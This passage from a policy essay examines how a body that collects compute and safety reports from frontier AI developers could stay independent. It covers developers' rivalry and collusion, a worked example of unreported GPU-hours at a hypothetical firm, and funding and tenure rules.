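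Rivalry also makes developers demand equal treatment. If the body let one company leave reinforcement learning out of its total, the others would want the same exemption. Each would also push for definitions that suited it. A company that designs its own chips would argue about how to convert them into H100-equivalents, while a company with large safety teams would want a broad definition of safety research. These disputes can help the body's staff, because each company will point out the flaws in the others' proposals.

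The companies have much less reason to quarrel over rules that burden them all equally. Every developer would prefer a higher threshold, fewer reports, smaller fines and more time to answer questions. A board of five rivals may agree completely on these points, and nobody on it would represent the public. Antitrust law offers little help either, since weak reporting rules don't raise prices in a way that a court could easily measure.

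Large developers may also accept demanding rules if these would burden smaller rivals more. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. His company competes with them, so he isn't neutral, but the plans for SAFA lend his accusation some support. Meta and many developers of open models would be outside the first round of assessments but could later fall under standards that their competitors had written. Meta's absence is partly its own choice, since Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

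A registry can benefit from the developers' rivalry and limit their collusion by letting them comment publicly on draft rules but not vote on them. The people who write the definitions would still hear the developers' objections, and everyone could see when all five companies asked for the same concession.

### Eighty million missing hours

Suppose Corvid rents 60,000 chips from a cloud provider for a 90-day quarter, and both must report the use. The provider reports 130 million GPU-hours, but Corvid reports 50 million for the same machines. At Corvid's usual speed, the missing 80 million hours amount to about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, enough for an unreported run above the American threshold.

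The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The provider may have counted chips that Corvid reserved but left idle, or a foreign subsidiary may have used them and filed separately. Someone has to ask, but if staff ask Corvid first and wait a month for an answer, a dishonest company would have a month to alter its logs. It would be safer to question Corvid, order it to keep all records, and warn the regulator on the same day.

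If the collating unit sits inside the regulator, the analyst who spots the gap can tell an inspector that afternoon. The regulator can demand the logs and examine the cluster. Under ARI's blueprint, it could also stop the work for 72 hours, and for longer if it went to court, but only on strong evidence of severe and imminent harm. A gap between two reports would not be enough on its own. The weakness of this design is that the analyst's warning may go no further if the head of the regulator has just assured Congress that Corvid is complying, and nobody outside the regulator can see that the warning exists.

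A separate agency adds a few days' delay if the law requires it to warn the regulator. If the law instead protects the filings as statistics, as CIPSEA does for some energy data, the analyst can ask Corvid to correct its figures but can't tell the regulator which company she is worried about, even though she may have found a secret frontier run.

The contractor's analyst would check the contract. If it names an official to call, the result is much the same as with the separate agency. If a board that includes developers has to approve the disclosure, the warning is delayed until the board's next meeting, and Corvid's rivals may learn about its run before the government does.

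An analyst at an industry-funded body might never see the gap. With no legal power to demand the provider's records, the body would need the provider's consent, and a provider that had invested in Corvid might refuse. If the analyst did see the gap, her chief executive would have to decide whether to accuse a company that paid perhaps a fifth of the budget. Under the White House Accord, the auditor would report the gap to Corvid's board committee, and the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

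| Design | Who hears about the gap | How soon after the reports arrive | Who can act | How the case can die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the regulator | The regulator's inspectors | The same day | The regulator | Its leaders prefer not to know |
| Separate agency with a duty to warn | Regulator and Corvid | A few days | The regulator | The regulator ignores the warning |
| Separate agency under statistical secrecy | Corvid only | Possibly never for the regulator | Nobody with Corvid's name | The law forbids the warning |
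| Non-profit contractor | Whoever the contract names | Days, or until the next board meeting | The regulator, once it knows | A board member objects |
| Industry-funded body without a law | Its managers, perhaps its board | No fixed limit | The body, as far as members have agreed | The member threatens to leave |

The unit inside the regulator is fastest, but the separate agency with a duty to warn is only a few days slower, and it leaves a record outside the regulator if the regulator does not act. That record justifies the delay when the reports describe work up to four months old. The delay would be too long for an escaped model or a theft in progress, so reports of either should go straight to the regulator, with a copy to the collating body.

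### One body or several

A single body can match a developer's report with the cloud provider's and check each published total against earlier ones. But it is also a single target for bribery, theft and funding cuts. Adding more bodies helps only if companies can't choose which one to report to. When derivatives traders could choose their repository, regulators got incompatible records. Banks that could choose their rating firm got inflated ratings.

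Two public bodies that receive the same core data are a better safeguard. Suppose each has a 70% chance of noticing a false report. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the second copies the first one's corrected figures, the chance stays at 30%. The second body therefore needs the original filings, though a short list of names, dates and totals from them would be enough for most checks and would give a spy much less than a full copy.

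ARI applies a similar idea to private auditors. In the last phase of its blueprint, a developer would choose one accredited verifier for each area of risk, and the government would assign another. A verifier that was lenient with the developer would risk disagreeing with the one the government assigned.

The American states could check a federal holder in the same way, if Congress let them. The recommendations that California's governor published in November would require independent testing and verification through every stage of training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state has also passed AB 1405, which will create a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If California had its own information about a run, a federal office would find it harder to ignore a false filing. Developers would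 reasonably object to filing twice, so the two offices should share one form and receive it at the same time.

### Rules that would keep it independent

Compulsory filing, for cloud providers as well as developers, matters most for the body's independence. If filing is voluntary, any company can threaten to leave, and the body has to please companies to keep operating. The law should also let the body's staff demand the logs behind a figure, because a right to receive forms is little use if a company falsifies them.

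AI developers can fund the collating body without compromising its independence, provided that they can't bargain over the amount. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is already funded this way. Listed companies must pay it a fee based on their size, and the SEC approves its budget. A similar levy on AI developers would remove the risk that a company stops paying in retaliation for something the body does. A government could still retaliate by cutting the budget, but a legislature could reduce that risk by setting several years' funding at once.

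A fixed term for the head of the body is useful but easy to overrate. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had one and was dismissed before it ended. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of federal agencies, so American courts may not uphold a law that allows a director to be removed only for misconduct. Countries with different constitutions can rely more on such laws. In the United States it would help to make dismissal politically harder, for instance by requiring the president to give Congress written reasons and by having a deputy from the career staff take over.

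To protect against leaks in both directions, access logs should cover the body's own staff as well as the regulator's, and an outside inspector should review them. Logging can't stop an insider from leaking, but an analyst who opened a company's audit plan a week before joining that company could be questioned about it.

The duty to warn should have a numerical threshold and a deadline, so that no one needs the courage to make an accusation. A law could require staff to notify the regulator within three working days whenever two reports on the same machines differ by more than 20%. Corvid's gap was over 60%. The threshold would produce false alarms, especially in the first year, while companies learned to count the same way. With only a handful of developers, the regulator could investigate every alarm.

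The warning achieves nothing if the regulator ignores it, so the body also needs a right to publish without anyone's approval. A quarterly notice that the regulator had left one discrepancy above the limit unanswered for 60 days would be enough for a legislator to start asking questions, and it wouldn't have to reveal Corvid's name or compute. The law should set the publication dates, so that the public would know from a missing notice that someone had stopped it.
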